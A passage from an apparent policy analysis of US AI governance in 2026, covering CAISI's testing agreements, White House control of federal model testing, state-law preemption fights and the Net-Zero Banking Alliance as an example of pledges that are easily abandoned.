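Both sides had reasons to keep the agreement. The developers got tests from experts who could draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and the new administration could examine unreleased models without imposing a regulation. In the compliance condition, a developer that values the tests has a very low or negative *c*, so it will keep the agreement even if nobody would penalise it for leaving. Biden's reporting duty lacked such support from the companies it covered and depended entirely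 on a president who wanted it.

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST. NIST's headings show the change of purpose, from agreements on "AI safety research, testing and evaluation" in 2024 to agreements on "frontier AI national security testing" in 2026. NIST still mentioned voluntary product improvements, but it now also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition".

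One test can serve both purposes. Measuring how well a model finds software flaws helps a developer choose safeguards and helps an intelligence official judge how far ahead of China the developer is. The two purposes compete when testers are short of time, because testing for a flaw that mainly harms ordinary users does little to help officials assess foreign rivals. NIST has not published the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the renegotiation ended any particular kind of test.

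### The White House takes more control

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for less than a week in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting director since then.

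In June, a week after Trump signed his own order on frontier models, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, adds that the White House told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers.

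The next month the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and left CAISI out of it, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

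Two former officials said in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

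Both effects are possible, but the informality is itself a problem. Outsiders cannot easily find out who approved a test or withheld a result, and a later administration could change the arrangement without having to revoke a public document.

| Part of federal testing | What happened after January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to share test results | Trump revoked Biden's order | Ended |
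| Testing centre | Two new names, three changes of director in 2026 | Survives with an acting director |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agreements | CAISI renegotiated them | Survive, with a national-security purpose |
| Published assessments | Officials told CAISI to stop in June 2026 | Halted |
| Review before release | Trump created a voluntary system in June 2026 | Exists, with unpublished criteria |

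### From 90 days to 30

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Newsday (2026). David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed the final version without a ceremony less than two weeks later.

Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the two versions were nearly identical. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences. Trump cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and he added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

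The cut probably matters less than it sounds, because participation was voluntary in both versions, so the minimum was always zero days. It would still matter to a cooperative developer whose model needed two months of testing. The cut also shows how easily a president can change an order, whereas weakening a bill in the same way would have required a majority of some committee or chamber.

Biden required developers to report results from their own tests. Trump abolished that requirement, then in his June order invited developers to let the government examine the model itself, and only for cyber capabilities. PPC Land overstates the similarity when it calls the order a voluntary version of almost exactly what Trump had abolished. Still, the administration now wanted information it had given up the right to demand. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said it had "belatedly discovered the need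 to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute supported the order overall but worried about the discretion it gave the NSA's director, who decides which models qualify. He told the Associated Press that the government could use this power against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Future NSA directors will have the same discretion unless a president changes the order.

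The administration can also pressure developers without the order. Its export restrictions in June kept two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns. A developer thinking of declining a voluntary test has to consider that officials may use powers like these instead. In October the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump created to coordinate AI policy, told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

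### Tests that outsiders cannot see

The White House completed its testing framework by the August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People familiar with the meeting described the document as a draft, so it may not have been final. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

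Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to get whatever score they wanted. But an insurer or customer cannot make a contract depend on a test if it can't see what the test measures or how the model scored.

Suppose an insurer offers liability insurance on condition that the developer gives the government access to every covered frontier model and fixes any serious problem before release. The insurer doesn't know which models are covered, because the threshold is classified, or whether officials found a serious problem. If the NSA raises the threshold midway through the policy year, a model that would have been covered in March might not be covered in September, and the insurer may never learn of the change.

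Suppose one of the developer's models breaks into a hospital's computers. The insurer refuses to pay because the developer never submitted the model, and the developer replies that the model was below the threshold. The court would need classified information to decide who was right, and the government could refuse to provide it. An insurer that foresees this dispute has little reason to offer developers a discount for taking part.

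PPC Land expects buyers and investors to notice which developers take part in the government's review. But a bank that wants to know how a model performed needs a second test by someone who can share the results with the bank.

Before officials stopped its publications, CAISI released technical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A bank considering one of those models could read the findings and base contract terms on them, which it cannot do with an assessment that stays inside the government.

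### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks have already shown how quickly companies can abandon a joint promise when politics changes. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with United Nations backing, and it later grew to more than 140 members. Members promised to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, set interim targets and report progress every year. The alliance could remove members that didn't comply, but it could not fine them.

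Republican officials in the United States accused the banks of colluding against fossil-fuel companies. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks, but all six remained members. After Trump won the November 2024 election, Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, followed by Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, and JPMorgan left on 7 January 2025. All six left before Trump took office, without any change in the law.

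Large Canadian and Japanese banks soon left too. The remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS withdrew that summer. In October the members voted to close the alliance, and it stopped operating immediately.

The timing suggests that the election raised *c*, the cost of keeping the promise, because American members could now expect federal as well as state investigations. *L* was close to zero, since a bank could leave without paying anything. The banks may have had other reasons to leave, including energy companies' strong demand for loans, but those would not explain why six competitors left within about a month.

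Leaving the alliance did not cancel promises the banks had made elsewhere. If a bank had signed a loan whose interest rate depended on the borrower's emissions, that term still applied until the loan ended or both sides agreed to change it. Several banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but they could drop those as easily as their membership. Wells Fargo dropped its targets in February 2025.

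European members also had legal duties to manage climate-related risks. In November 2025, a month after the alliance closed, the European Central Bank imposed a €187,650 penalty on the Spanish bank Abanca for missing a deadline to assess its exposure to those risks. These duties are much narrower than the alliance's promise, because they protect banks from losses and don't require them to finance fewer emissions. European lawmakers also weakened some climate rules in 2025 by postponing reporting duties for many companies, but they had to pass legislation to do it.

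The Trump administration created the Accord and has not treated membership of an AI safety agreement as a reason to investigate a company. A later president could regard the Accord as a cartel of large developers. The subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown in AI development already make a similar accusation. A signatory that wanted to avoid the dispute could withdraw by issuing a statement, as the banks did.

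### Federal attempts to override state laws

Trump cannot revoke a state statute, so his administration has looked for other ways to weaken state AI laws. The strongest is preemption, in which a valid federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump responded on 11 December with Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase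 State AI* (2026).

States kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its audit law in 2026. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

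Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI law in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement before any court had ruled on the suits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change, but the case shows that opponents can help undo a statute without winning in court.

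The FTC then tried a different argument, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which a state law like Colorado's would be invalid to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges are free to disagree with it. By late November neither the FTC's argument nor the Justice Department's task force had produced a court ruling on the question.

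### The preemption bills in Congress

A federal statute would be a much greater threat to state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

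Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois have turned voluntary safety practices into law by imposing these duties. The bill would exempt general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for children, and the terms on which states buy AI. A state could therefore still require an audit as a condition of buying a developer's AI.

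On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would set a federal minimum and let states exceed it. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress required an audit every two years. Under Trahan's version, Illinois could keep its annual audits, but the federal rule would override a state's requirement for an audit every three years. Under the July version, another state's annual audit requirement could be invalid because it added to the developer's obligations. Trahan's approach would make developers' promises harder to weaken, but developers would face different rules in different states.

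Views on preemption do not divide neatly by party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He criticised the bill's three-year limit on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At the same event, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. A national rule saves small companies money, but if it replaces state law and then becomes outdated, states cannot fill the gap until the three years are over.

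The November elections made quick preemption less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats have too few seats for either, so they will need Republican votes to pass a strong federal testing law over Trump's objections. Republicans also cannot pass preemption without Democratic votes.

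### How each kind of commitment can end

| Form | Who can undo it | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company | The same day | Six American banks left the net-zero alliance in about a month |
| Agency agreement | Either side, depending on its terms | Days or weeks; officials can also stop using it | CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements |
| Executive order | The president | The same day | Biden's order lasted less than 15 months |
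| Private contract | Both sides together, or one side at expiry or under an exit clause | Often one to three years | Climate terms in loans outlived the banks' alliance |
| Insurance term | The insurer, usually at renewal | Usually within a year | Insurers could add AI exclusions from January 2026 |
| Statute | The legislature, Congress through preemption, or a court | Usually months or years | Colorado replaced its 2024 law in 2026 |

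The periods for contracts and insurance are typical rather than fixed. A customer with a three-year contract can hold its supplier to a testing clause through an election, but a customer whose supplier can leave on 30 days' notice has much less protection. An insurer usually has to wait until renewal to add an exclusion, but it can then change its terms for commercial reasons even if the government stays the same.

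Governments can also interfere with private contracts. Hegseth's measures against Anthropic pressured its customers as well as the company, and an export restriction can make it illegal for a developer to deliver what it has promised. But officials need a legal power that covers the case, and the affected company can challenge them in court, whereas a company can drop its own pledge without any legal power or anyone's consent.

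A statute can lose its effect without being repealed if the officials who enforce it lose interest. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, so a new attorney general could stop bringing cases. An election can also produce a more active enforcer. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas in November, and their candidate will take over enforcement of an AI law that a Republican legislature passed.

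American elections don't change foreign laws, but foreign regulators may still need American officials to allow access to AI models. Before the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Anthropic told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share its Mythos model, according to people cited by CNBC. The Commission reached an agreement on access by June.

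Congress could make federal testing more durable by establishing the centre in statute, as Obernolte has proposed. A president could then not abolish it without Congress, though Congress would still have to fund it every year and the White House could still influence its leaders. A statute could also require the centre to publish its criteria and at least a short summary of each result. Insurers and buyers could then refer to its tests in their contracts.

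If a customer's contract requires every new model to pass a CAISI evaluation and names no alternative, the supplier can no longer show that it has complied once officials close the centre or stop it from confirming results. The customer must then waive the clause or argue about what it means. The customer can avoid this by naming an independent evaluator to take over if the government stops testing, and by stating which tests the evaluator must run and who may see the results.
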